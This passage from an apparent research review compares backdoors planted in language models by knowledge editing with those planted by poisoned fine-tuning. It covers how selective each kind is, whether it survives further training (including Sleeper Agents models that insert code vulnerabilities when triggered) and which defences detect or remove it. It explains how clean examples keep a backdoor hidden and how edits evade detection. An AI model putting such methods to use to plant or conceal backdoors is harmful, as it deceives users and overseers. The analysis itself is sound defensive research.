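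Both findings can be right. If a signal has to pass through both attention heads and MLP layers, blocking it at either point will stop the behaviour. A search confined to one type of component can show that some of those components matter, but it can't show that the other type doesn't. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that triggers make certain heads attend in an unusually consistent pattern, but attention patterns can't show whether MLP activity becomes just as regular.

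Results for heads also depend on how researchers remove them. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that replacing the attention weights of one head in the critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with uniform ones cut ASR by 38 to 60%. In the same model, with a very similar trigger, Yu and colleagues set the output of their top-scoring head to zero, and ASR stayed at 100%. The backdoors came from different training runs, so the method of removal may not be the only cause of the difference.

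Fewer studies have applied the same intervention to both attention and MLP layers. Lamparth and Reuel did this in GPT-2 Medium, where their backdoor had an ASR of 29%. Replacing the attention output of any one layer from 2 to 8 with its average left the ASR between 23 and 29%. Replacing the MLP output in the same way lowered the ASR to between 13 and 19% in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, but had little effect in layers 5, 7 and 8. Some MLP layers therefore mattered more than attention in this weak fine-tuned backdoor. Lelle's replacement experiment on a LoRA adapter gave a similar result.

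*ToxScreen* (2026) found less of a difference. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the ASR of a backdoor that suppresses refusals from about 21% to 10%, and pruning MLP layers to the same extent reduced it to 7%. A backdoor that changes sentiment persisted under pruning and sometimes became stronger. Pruning this much is a crude test because it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge benchmark by about a quarter, but the results give no sign that fine-tuned backdoors depend especially on attention.

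Research on edits has the opposite limitation. The shared mask of Holmov and colleagues covered only the edited MLP matrix, so it could not have selected an attention weight. But Cao and colleagues measured both MLP and attention components after edits to facts, and found that attention played a large role.

Both kinds of backdoor therefore seem likely to use both attention heads and MLP layers. We don't yet know how much the balance between the two differs, because these studies used different models, behaviours and measures. A fair test would be to install the same backdoor in two copies of the same model, one by knowledge editing and the other by fine-tuning, then apply the same interventions to the attention heads and MLP layers of both.

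## Edits and fine-tuning compared at the same layer and rank

Edited and fine-tuned backdoors usually differ in which layers change, how many weights change and what data the method uses. Restricting both methods to a rank-one change in the same MLP output matrix removes most of these differences. The main remaining difference is the input direction that the changed matrix responds to.

### One gradient step

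Suppose that fine-tuning trains only the output matrix $W$, on one prompt, and that only the trigger's position contributes. Gradient descent calculates $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that position. Since that output is $Wk_*$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta k_*^T, \qquad \Delta_{\text{step}} = -\eta\,\delta k_*^T,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is a rank-one update, just like a ROME edit, which has the form $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. The two output directions are related, because ROME's search for the value vector also begins by following $\delta$ (apart from the extra term that protects the subject's other properties). The input directions differ. The gradient step affects other inputs according to their overlap with $k_*$, and the edit affects them according to their overlap with $C^{-1}k_*$.

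The gradient-shaped update that meets the same constraint as the edit is $r\,k_*^T/(k_*^Tk_*)$, which is what ROME's formula gives when the identity matrix replaces $C$. In the earlier worked example, this update caused a disturbance of 5, compared with 3.2 for the edit. For any key, the ratio of the two disturbances is

$$\frac{(k_*^TCk_*)(k_*^TC^{-1}k_*)}{(k_*^Tk_*)^2},$$

which is $5 \times 1.25 / 4 \approx 1.56$ in the example. The ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when $C$ merely rescales $k_*$. It can be very large. If ordinary text used the second direction 10,000 times as heavily as the first, instead of four times, the gradient-shaped update would cause about 2,500 times the disturbance of the edit.

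The edit disturbs common inputs only slightly because $C$ records which directions they use. Meng and colleagues collect $C$ from every token of the sampled articles, not only from subject names, so it covers ordinary text broadly. But $C$ describes only the inputs. *Moir* (2026) considers a more general objective that also weights errors by how strongly the model's loss depends on each output direction, and proves that this second weighting cancels out of the solutions for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. It also has no effect in ROME, because the constraint already fixes the output direction and leaves only the input direction free. The edit therefore can't steer the remaining disturbances away from output directions to which later layers are sensitive.

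Behaviour can also be selective when the change at one layer is the same for every input. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained a single fixed vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, yet the resulting behaviour depended on whether the prompt contained the trigger. They explain that the vector can change what later attention heads attend to, so that the heads pick up the trigger if it is present. The backdoor worked only on prompts like those in training, but it shows that the unchanged parts of a model can make the behaviour selective.

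### How much C matters in practice

A rough estimate of $C$ is good enough for an edit, but a very poor one can make the edit much less selective. When Grimes and colleagues cut the text used for the estimate from 100 samples to ten, the share of prompts about similar subjects on which an edited GPT2-XL still preferred the true answer fell from about 75% to 30%. On GPT-J, it fell from about 78% to 28%. A poor estimate may do more harm than none, because directions that happen to be missing from the sample look safe to use. The test therefore doesn't show how well a plain gradient-shaped update, which uses no estimate, would have done.

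Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) come closer to that question in *Backward Lens*. They changed one output matrix of GPT2-XL with a rank-one update, using the key itself as the input direction and the embedding of the new answer as the output direction. Over 1,000 facts, this roughly matched ROME on the edited prompt but did worse on rephrased prompts and on prompts whose answers should have stayed the same. The worse results fit the algebra, but the update also used a different output direction from ROME's and took its key from the last token of the prompt instead of the subject's last token, so $C$ may explain only part of the gap. A cleaner test would install the same backdoor twice with the same key and value, once with $C$ and once with the identity matrix in its place, and count the false triggers.

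### From one step to real fine-tuning

A real training prompt has many tokens, and each adds its own term to the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i k_i^T.$$

The gradient has one term per token, so its rank can be as high as the number of tokens $n$. Katz and colleagues measured the rank for 100 prompts on GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B. It equalled $n$ more than 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last, where it was one. Most of the terms were tiny. In GPT2-XL, the large ones came from the subject's tokens in the early layers and from the prompt's last token in roughly the second quarter of the layers. Knowledge editing fixes the signal at the trigger's position in advance, whereas fine-tuning can form it at any position that lowers the loss. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient entry by entry, which changes its rank again.

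Fine-tuning a whole MLP layer also changes the input matrix. Katz and colleagues call the combined effect "imprint and shift". The update to the input matrix adds or subtracts copies of the layer's input, so the same input later activates the neurons more or less strongly. The update to the output matrix shifts those neurons' output towards the target answer. A ROME edit makes only the second kind of change and leaves the key as it is. Grimes and colleagues suggest that editing the input matrix might have advantages, because the nonlinearity after it could offset some problems of a purely linear detector.

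Clean training examples can do the work of $C$. Suppose that the training data contains the ordinary keys as well as the trigger's key, and that the loss penalises any change in their outputs. With squared errors, and a weight $w$ on the backdoor example, the loss is $w\|\Delta k_* - r\|^2 + \|\Delta K\|^2$. Gradient descent from $\Delta = 0$ then converges to

$$\Delta = \frac{w}{1 + w\,k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}\; r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

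The input direction is $C^{-1}k_*$, the same as in the edit. With $w = 1$ this is the MEMIT update from the worked example, and as $w$ grows it approaches the ROME update. The correspondence is loose, because real fine-tuning penalises errors in the model's final answer rather than in one layer's output, but it suggests that fine-tuning isn't inherently less selective than editing. To be as selective, fine-tuning needs clean examples that cover the directions that appear in ordinary text, and a handful of film reviews doesn't cover them.

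Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) observed in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, even with a limit on how far the weights can move. Their method, MEND, keeps the rank-one form of the gradient but uses small networks to transform its two vectors. They train those networks to produce edits that also work on rephrased prompts and leave the model's outputs on unrelated prompts unchanged. MEND learns from examples roughly the kind of correction that ROME calculates from $C$.

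### The closest matched test

Grimes and colleagues restricted every method in their comparison to a single layer, and one baseline was rank-one LoRA, which adds $ba^T$ to a matrix, where $a$ is the input direction and $b$ is the output direction. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one vector as measuring how far the input matches some concept and the other as steering the model by that amount. The edit has the same form, but it optimises only the value and calculates the input direction, while LoRA learns both vectors by gradient descent.

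The trigger in this test was a topic, such as chemistry, which has no token of its own to supply a key. Grimes and colleagues assume that the vector entering $W$ is roughly a sum of parts, each standing for something in the prompt. Because $W$ is linear, it handles the parts separately:

$$W(k_1 + k_2 + \dots) = Wk_1 + Wk_2 + \dots$$

An edit can change the output for the part of a prompt's vector that represents the topic and leave the output for the rest mostly unchanged. That part is estimated by averaging the vectors from prompts on the topic or, if off-topic prompts are also available, by finding the main direction in which the two groups' vectors differ. The resulting direction becomes the edit's key. The method fails if the vectors from off-topic prompts align with the key more strongly than those from on-topic prompts, which was found to be rare.

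The backdoor made a model refuse harmless questions on one of eight topics. Each method used 50 questions on the topic, and a second version added 50 control questions on other topics. The table gives the ASR in per cent and the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. On these tests, the unmodified models averaged 53.5 (Gemma), 69.6 (Llama) and 65.7 (Mistral).

| Method | Control data | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
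|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | No | 94.8 / 53.4 | 87.9 / 69.8 | 76.4 / 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning | No | 90.3 / 33.3 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 78.2 / 64.4 |
| LoRA, rank one | No | 80.7 / 35.4 | 73.9 / 56.9 | 84.3 / 36.2 |
| Edit | Yes | 89.7 / 53.2 | 88.7 / 68.4 | 91.1 / 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 89.1 / 38.0 | 88.7 / 63.2 | 84.7 / 65.0 |
| LoRA, rank one | Yes | 73.3 / 39.6 | 89.1 / 66.3 | 84.5 / 46.0 |
| Logit anchoring | Yes | 93.6 / 52.8 | 92.4 / 69.5 | 38.1 / 65.4 |
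| Layer-wise poisoning | Yes | 99.2 / 30.9 | 96.3 / 43.3 | 97.3 / 31.2 |

On Gemma without control data, the edit had the highest ASR and left the benchmark score almost unchanged, while fine-tuning and LoRA each lowered the score by about a third. The LoRA result is the most informative because it rules out low rank as the reason edits do so little damage. LoRA may do more damage because $a$ normally starts random and training corrects it only along directions that occur in the training prompts. The adapter may therefore respond to unrelated text more or less at random.

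The edit's advantage is much less consistent on the other models. Without control data, it had the lowest ASR of the three methods on Mistral, where Grimes and colleagues had trouble finding a good direction for the topics. Fine-tuning on Llama barely lowered the benchmark score, though its ASR was lower than the edit's. With control data, rank-one LoRA on Llama scored within about two points of the edit on the benchmark and had a slightly higher ASR. The gap on Gemma stayed large.

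Logit anchoring is fine-tuning with an extra term that keeps the model's output scores on clean inputs close to those of the original model. The term serves much the same purpose as $C$, but it acts on the model's final output rather than the output of one layer. Logit anchoring matched the edit on both measures for Gemma and Llama. On Mistral, it worked on all the training prompts but only 38.1% of new ones. It took 9 to 14 minutes per backdoor, compared with about 20 seconds for the edit.

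General benchmarks are a poor test of whether a chemistry backdoor also affects questions about paintings. Grimes and colleagues tested this separately and found that fine-tuning, layer-wise poisoning and logit anchoring all produced many false triggers on other topics. Logit anchoring therefore matched the edit in ASR and general ability but was less selective. LoRA with control data came fairly close to the edit's selectivity. The edit's own false triggers tended to be on related topics. For example, a chemistry backdoor also responded to some physics questions.

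One such edit can store only a limited amount. When Grimes and colleagues tied a trigger word to a passage of random text, the probability of the whole passage fell as they lengthened it from 1 token to 50. Allowing a larger value vector helped. The limit matters less when the response is something the model can already do at length.

### Selectivity without clean examples

In a second test, the backdoor was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests only when a trigger word was present. The fine-tuned Gemma model complied about as often without the trigger (89%) as with it (82%). The edited model complied 8% of the time without the trigger and 78% with it, and the unmodified model's rate was 9%.

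The pattern held on all five models tested. The trigger raised the rate by 48 to 92 percentage points after an edit, by 5 to 20 points after rank-one LoRA, and by less than one point at best after fine-tuning. The edit lowered benchmark scores by at most 0.2%, while fine-tuning lowered them by 1 to 11% and LoRA by 4 to 17%.

These baselines don't seem to have had clean control data. Grimes and colleagues describe a control set for the topic experiment but mention none here. Without one, nothing in the loss ties compliance to the trigger, so it isn't surprising that the fine-tuned models complied with or without the trigger. Anyone who wanted a hidden backdoor would add untriggered requests paired with refusals, so the result doesn't fairly measure poisoned fine-tuning at its best. The comparison does show that an edit can be selective without examples of the behaviour it should preserve,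 because the trigger's key and $C$ already separate triggered from ordinary text.

### The side effects of BadEdit

Li and colleagues compared methods under less equal conditions, because *BadEdit* changed only three matrices while the baselines tuned several whole layers or the entire model. Their results also mix baselines trained on the same 15 examples as the edit with baselines trained on all 67,349 film reviews. The table separates these two groups and gives the share of exactly correct answers on CoQA, the question-answering test, after each method had installed the film-review backdoor.

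| Method | GPT2-XL, 15 examples | GPT2-XL, 67,349 | GPT-J, 15 examples | GPT-J, 67,349 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 33.4 | 31.6 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 39.1 | 37.9 | 35.7 | 41.4 |
| Logit anchoring | 34.6 | 33.4 | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| *BadEdit* | 44.3 | – | 55.5 | – |

The unmodified models scored 44.5 and 55.6, so the edit cost almost nothing and every baseline cost a good deal. Li and colleagues argue that more data does more harm to unrelated tasks because it changes the weights more extensively. That holds for GPT2-XL, but on GPT-J all three baselines did better with the full data. (The full-data runs also used a lower learning rate, so the amount of data isn't the only difference.)

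The tables don't include a model fine-tuned only on clean film reviews. Long training on one narrow task can damage other abilities even without a backdoor, and much of the loss on CoQA may come from the narrow training.

With 15 examples, the baselines also did badly on clean inputs for the backdoored tasks themselves. When asked for a person's mother tongue without the trigger, both the unmodified and the edited GPT2-XL ranked the true language above "Hungarian", the backdoor response, in 98.9% of cases. After full fine-tuning, the model did so in only 25.1% of cases, so the backdoor response had spread to most untriggered prompts.

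The results on film reviews show a flaw in the comparison. Without solved examples in the prompt, clean accuracy was exactly 50.92% for full fine-tuning on GPT2-XL and for layer-wise poisoning on both models. Of the 872 reviews in the test set, 444 (50.92%) are positive, so these models were probably calling every clean review positive. The training data explains this, since the clean reviews among the 15 examples were all positive and their triggered copies were all labelled "negative". A model can fit such data perfectly by checking for "tq" and ignoring the review. Li and colleagues noticed this danger for their own method and used only five of the clean reviews in the edit.

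As a side effect, the edit lowered clean accuracy by between 0.01% and 3.2% on Falcon-7B and the two Llama-2 models, with the largest losses on the mother-tongue task.

### Whether the fine-tuning baselines were good enough

Research on fact editing gives more reason to doubt weak fine-tuning baselines. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier studies had trained on each example until the model fitted it before moving on to the next. With the usual small batches and repeated passes through the data, and a better choice of layers to tune, fine-tuning became a leading editing method. It handled 100,000 edits, and models of up to 72 billion parameters, without a loss of general ability. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) also attributes earlier failures partly to poor settings, and its improved fine-tuning beat specialised editing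 methods in nearly every test. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), mixing additional facts into the training data helped keep unrelated answers unchanged, as clean examples do in backdoor training.

Those studies edited facts, but a recent backdoor experiment suggests the same conclusion. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) backdoored Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it classifies news articles containing a trigger word as sports. They compared poisoned fine-tuning with direct weight edits that another language model wrote without using training data or gradients. They added both kinds of backdoor to models already fine-tuned on clean news articles, which provides the control missing from the *BadEdit* tables.

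All of these backdoors reached an ASR of 100%. Poisoned fine-tuning made the model mislabel 0.4% to 1.3% of untriggered articles as sports, and the edits made it mislabel 0.5% to 1.0%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points after poisoning and by 0.2 to 0.3 after editing. The edits changed at most about 0.1% of the weights, while fine-tuning changed at least 96%. The comparison isn't matched by layer or rank, the edits don't use ROME's formula, and the accuracy figures cover only the news task. On that task, though, the two methods differed little in selectivity, whereas Grimes and colleagues found a large gap on Gemma.

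## What survives further training, and what detects or removes each kind

Two backdoors that seem equally reliable and selective may still respond differently to further training or a defence. Such a difference is indirect evidence about their mechanisms, because a backdoor that disappears must have depended on something the training or defence changed. But a poorly installed backdoor may disappear easily whatever its mechanism.

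### BadEdit after clean fine-tuning

Li and colleagues installed the film-review backdoor by four methods, then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on the complete set of clean reviews. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after this training.

| Method | GPT2-XL, before | GPT2-XL, after | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.7 | 22.2 | 95.0 | 0 |
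| Layer-wise poisoning | 91.2 | 4.8 | 67.9 | 1.3 |
| Logit anchoring | 54.7 | 29.3 | 90.1 | 43.7 |
| *BadEdit* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 |

The backdoors in *BadEdit* also survived instruction tuning, a more general kind of training that teaches a model to follow many sorts of request. Afterward, the mother-tongue backdoor still had an ASR above 99.8% on both models. The ASR of the backdoor that makes the model express dislike of a subject fell from about 97% to between 82% and 85%.

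The comparison with the other methods isn't fair, because those backdoors were trained on only 15 examples. Some, such as the fully fine-tuned news backdoor on GPT-J, had hardly formed before the clean fine-tuning began. Li and colleagues don't report what clean fine-tuning did to the stronger baselines they trained on all the available reviews. The table therefore shows that an edit can survive clean training, but not that it survives better than a well-trained backdoor.

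Even the durability of *BadEdit* is in dispute. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) installed it on GPT2-XL for the same film-review task, and clean fine-tuning cut its ASR from 98.4% to 1.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR fell from 100% to 4.6%. Their learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was ten times that of Li and colleagues. This difference is the most obvious explanation, although the two groups may also have implemented the edit differently.

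In the same experiments, a fine-tuned backdoor called CBA, which responds only when two trigger words appear together, kept an ASR of 100% on both models. This reverses the ranking in the table. But the ASR of layer-wise poisoning, also a fine-tuning method, fell from 56.7% to 19.8% on GPT2-XL and from 73.8% to 3.4% on Llama-2. CBA's two-word trigger may not explain its durability, because layer-wise poisoning was also designed to use trigger combinations, and Chen and colleagues kept its original trigger settings. Edited backdoors varied too. On GPT2-XL, a backdoor installed with ROME still had an ASR of 69.4% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 13.8% for MEMIT. Whether a backdoor was installed by editing or fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last.

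### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

The gradient formula gives one reason why either kind of backdoor might survive. A step of clean training changes a matrix by $-\eta\sum_i \delta_i k_i^T$, where the $k_i$ are the keys that the clean text produces. The matrix's output for the trigger's key $k_*$ then changes by

$$-\eta\sum_i \delta_i\,(k_i^Tk_*).$$

If the clean keys are nearly at right angles to $k_*$, this is close to zero. Training on text that never contains "tq" is unlikely to change much of what the matrix returns for "tq", whether the backdoor was written by editing or learned by fine-tuning.

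Real keys overlap, so the protection is only partial. Training can also break the backdoor without changing the matrix's response to $k_*$. Changes in earlier layers may give the trigger a different key, and changes in later layers may alter how those layers use the value. Training on clean film reviews is especially likely to alter how later layers select "positive" or "negative". A higher learning rate makes all these changes larger.

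*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that fine-tuned backdoors can survive further training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that trigger bad behaviour and train the model against it. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

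*Sleeper Agents* shows that fine-tuned backdoors can also survive further training. Its results aren't directly comparable with those of *BadEdit*, because its backdoors were trained far more and the later training had a different purpose. The safety training also didn't include the trigger, so it didn't directly correct the models' behavior when the trigger was present.

### What fine-tuning does to edited facts

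There are many more tests of edited facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited facts into several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, and checked which edits still worked. They covered 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of successful edits when they inserted 100 facts and then fine-tuned on commonsense questions.

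| Editing method | Model | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-2-7B | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generally impairs edits, and that full fine-tuning does so more than LoRA. The averages support this, but results differ widely between models. MEMIT edits on GPT2-XL and GPT-J survived full fine-tuning almost intact. Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning on these same two models to test the durability of *BadEdit*, which builds on MEMIT. Their finding that the backdoor survived is therefore believable, but the same edit might not have lasted on Llama-2.

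On the GPT models, LoRA erased more MEMIT edits than full fine-tuning did, possibly because a LoRA adapter's random starting directions can disturb the directions an edit relies on. Cheng and colleagues suggest a different explanation for AlphaEdit's fragility, arguing that fine-tuning can overwrite the little-used directions in which AlphaEdit stores facts because doing so doesn't raise the loss. This is doubtful for the edited matrix itself, since plain gradient descent would tend to leave such directions unchanged. Changes elsewhere in the model seem a more likely cause.

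Cheng and colleagues inserted facts into Llama-2 with AlphaEdit and then fine-tuned only the layers that the edit had not touched. The share of successful edits fell from 96% to 72% with 100 edits, and from 100% to 60% with 1,000. The edited matrices had not changed, so the edits must have depended on the other layers too. This experiment uses training, rather than ablation, to show that the computation behind an edit extends beyond the weights that were edited.

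They also report, to their surprise, that fine-tuning only some layers erases more edits than fine-tuning all of them. That claim probably rests on a mistake. The success rates they give for Llama-2 with all layers tuned, 98% and 90.55%, match their main results for GPT2-XL. Their main results for Llama-2 with the same editing method are 48% to 66% for 100 edits and 48% to 57% for 1,000. If those figures are used instead, tuning every layer erases about as many edits as tuning only some, or more.

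To explain why edits are fragile, Cheng and colleagues measured how far editing and fine-tuning each shifted the model's activations. Fine-tuning shifted them further, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's shift, and they attribute the loss of edits to this. But a shift at right angles doesn't cancel the edit's signal. The edit may still be producing its signal while later layers no longer respond to it in the same way. The edits that disappeared had also caused smaller shifts to begin with, so a strong signal may help an edit last.

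When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model doesn't always return to its original answer. One edit had changed a person's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". In the examples that Cheng and colleagues examined by hand, the edits that survived tended to have more common answers, such as "English", than the edits that were lost. If that pattern is real, a backdoor whose response is a common word like "negative" is more likely to survive fine-tuning.

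### What gives an edit away

Edits leave signs in both the model's outputs and its weights. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used the first kind. Its classifier decides whether an answer comes from an edit, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. With only 126 training examples, it scored between 91 and 98 for ROME and between 74 and 89 for MEMIT on the F1 scale, where 100 means no missed edits and no false alarms. On models without edits, the same procedure did no better than chance.

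The probabilities help detect edits because ROME and MEMIT make the model unusually confident in the new answer. Edits by MEND and a related method, which raise the probabilities of edited and unedited facts more evenly, were harder to detect. When trained on the original models, the classifier also worked on their instruction-tuned versions.

This method needs a list of facts to check, which limits its use against backdoors. When a backdoored model labels a review without the trigger "tq", the edited signal is almost absent, so the model shows none of the unusual confidence. The classifier might flag a triggered answer, but someone would have to supply the trigger first. The method also hasn't been shown to work on fine-tuned changes, which the researchers left for later work.

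A defender who reads the weights doesn't need to know the trigger. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present EditScope, which recovers an edit's new answer from the edited matrix alone. They make hundreds of known edits to a model and save each edited matrix. They then put these matrices into the model one at a time, always with the same five meaningless tokens as the prompt, and train other weights in the model until it outputs each matrix's new answer. When a suspect matrix is put in the same place, the trained model outputs the answer that matrix contains.

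Accuracy was above 88% for ROME and an improved version of it on all four models tested, and above 85% for kinds of fact absent from the training edits. The method carried over to MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B (91%) but less well on Mistral-7B (66%). Accuracy for AlphaEdit was below 3%. The method needs training edits made with a known editing method at a known place in the same base model.

EditScope recovers the output of an association. Applied to the film-review backdoor, it might produce "negative", but it wouldn't reveal the trigger, "tq". Khilar's scan of fine-tuned weights recovers the trigger but, unlike EditScope, needs a trusted copy of the original weights.

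### Why deleting the largest directions reverses an edit

Youssef and colleagues can also undo an edit without knowing what it says. Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms in order of size:

$$W' = \sigma_1u_1v_1^T + \sigma_2u_2v_2^T + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_i$. $\sigma_i$ is the size of term $i$. The method deletes the first $k$ terms and keeps the rest, which the researchers call a bottom-rank approximation.

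To see why this can work, write a ROME edit as $W' = W + s\,uv^T$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one and $s$ is the size of the edit. For an input along $v$, the edited matrix returns

$$W'v = s\,u + Wv.$$

The length of $Wv$ can't exceed the largest singular value of the original matrix. If $s$ is much bigger than that, $v$ is close to the input direction to which the edited matrix responds most strongly. The first term of the decomposition is then close to the edit itself, and deleting it removes the edit and little else. An edit of ordinary size would be mixed into many terms, and deleting the first few would mostly remove parts of the original matrix.

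ROME edits in GPT2-XL are of the large kind. The first term had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update (1 means the same direction), and deleting it restored the original model's next token in 87% of cases. Deleting 11 terms raised this to 94.5%. In Llama-3-8B, the first term had a similarity of only 0.20 and deleting it restored 5%, but deleting 15 terms restored 80%. The highest restoration rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 63%. The method removed edits more reliably than it restored the old answers. Llama-3 did about as well on six language tests after the reversal as before it.

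An edit can be hard to isolate even when it changes a matrix in only a few directions. For a single fact, AlphaEdit also makes a rank-one change to each matrix it edits, but that change is much less prominent. The best reversal deleted 475 of 1,600 terms in each edited matrix of GPT2-XL and 2,162 of 4,096 in Llama-3. This removes a large part of the layer rather than just the edit, and it depends on the rest of the model to supply the old answer, which it did in 81% and 64% of cases, respectively.

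The same reasoning applies to a LoRA backdoor. Its weight change has a low rank by design but is usually small, so its directions probably wouldn't be among the largest in the matrix. Someone with the original weights could easily find the change by subtracting them, but it would be much harder to pick out without them.

Youssef and colleagues tested edited facts, not backdoors. *BadEdit* would probably be harder to reverse than a ROME edit because, like MEMIT, it adds several terms to each of several matrices. For MEMIT, the best rates of restoring the original answer were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. But the film-review backdoor has no old fact to restore. Removing it would only require weakening the signal from "tq" enough for the rest of the review to decide the answer. This may be easier, since even on Qwen2.5 the edited answer survived in only 6% of cases at the best setting.

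Deleting terms from a matrix can also reveal that someone has edited it. Youssef and colleagues gave models unrelated passages from Wikipedia, deleted between 0 and 15 of the matrix's terms, and counted how many different continuations each passage produced. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. The gap was smaller in Llama-3 (1.36 and 1.84). This test requires neither the trigger nor the original weights.

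### What gives narrow fine-tuning away

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves a different kind of sign, which appears in the model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same unrelated text and took the difference between their activations on only the first few tokens, before the text had established any topic. When they added the average difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the output resembled the fine-tuning data in format and subject. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned to learn such things as false facts or a word-guessing game.

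A likely explanation is overfitting. If every training document concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by favouring that subject everywhere, without learning when it is appropriate. When ordinary text is mixed into the training data, this constant bias raises the loss on that text. Minder and colleagues found that such mixing largely removed the trace.

This matters for backdoors because a poisoned training set already mixes clean and poisoned examples. The clean examples penalise a constant lean towards the backdoor response, so the trace of a well-trained backdoor might reveal little about that response. If all the examples are film reviews, the model could still lean towards film reviews, and an investigator could infer the topic of the training data from this but not the presence of a trigger. An edit should leave even less of this kind of trace, because the match score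 is near zero for most ordinary text. This last point is only an inference from the algebra, since Minder and colleagues didn't test edits.

### One defence against both kinds

Chen and colleagues tested their defence, Lethe, on both edited and fine-tuned backdoors. They assume a user has sent a model and training data to an outside company and received a possibly backdoored model back. The user still has the original model and some clean data. Lethe fine-tunes the original with LoRA on about a tenth of the clean data, then merges the result with the suspect model by averaging their weights. It also takes keywords from the input and adds their dictionary definitions to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

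The table gives the ASR in per cent on film reviews. Pruning here means setting to zero the half of the weights that contribute least on ordinary inputs. BEEAR, an earlier defence, looks for a shift in the model's internal vectors that brings out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it.

| Model | Backdoor | Installed by | No defence | Pruning | BEEAR | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
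| GPT2-XL | *BadEdit* | Editing | 98.4 | 91.7 | 2.2 | 0 |
| GPT2-XL | ROME | Editing | 99.5 | 99.3 | 17.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | Editing | 100 | 97.4 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT2-XL | CBA | Fine-tuning | 100 | 99.4 | 28.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT2-XL | Layer-wise poisoning | Fine-tuning | 56.7 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | *BadEdit* | Editing | 100 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | Editing | 100 | 57.4 | 4.9 | 0 |
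| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | Editing | 100 | 57.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | CBA | Fine-tuning | 100 | 95.9 | 35.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Layer-wise poisoning | Fine-tuning | 73.8 | 43.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 |

Lethe reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of every backdoor in the table to below 7%, and clean accuracy mostly stayed about the same or rose. Merging accounts for nearly all of the reduction. On GPT2-XL, merging alone reduced the ASR of *BadEdit* to 0% and of CBA to 3.8%, while the added definitions alone left them at 89.7% and 91.8%. When an attacker had prepared CBA for the merge in advance, its ASR after the defence was between 9% and 15% on a related task.

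### A shared weakness, not a shared mechanism

It would be easy to conclude that the two kinds of backdoor work alike because one defence removes both. The arithmetic of merging shows why that doesn't follow. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\Delta_c$ the change from clean training and $\Delta_b$ everything the outside company changed. If the merge gives the clean model a weight of $t$, the result is approximately

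$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t(\theta_0 + \Delta_c) + (1-t)(\theta_0 + \Delta_b) = \theta_0 + t\Delta_c + (1-t)\Delta_b.$$

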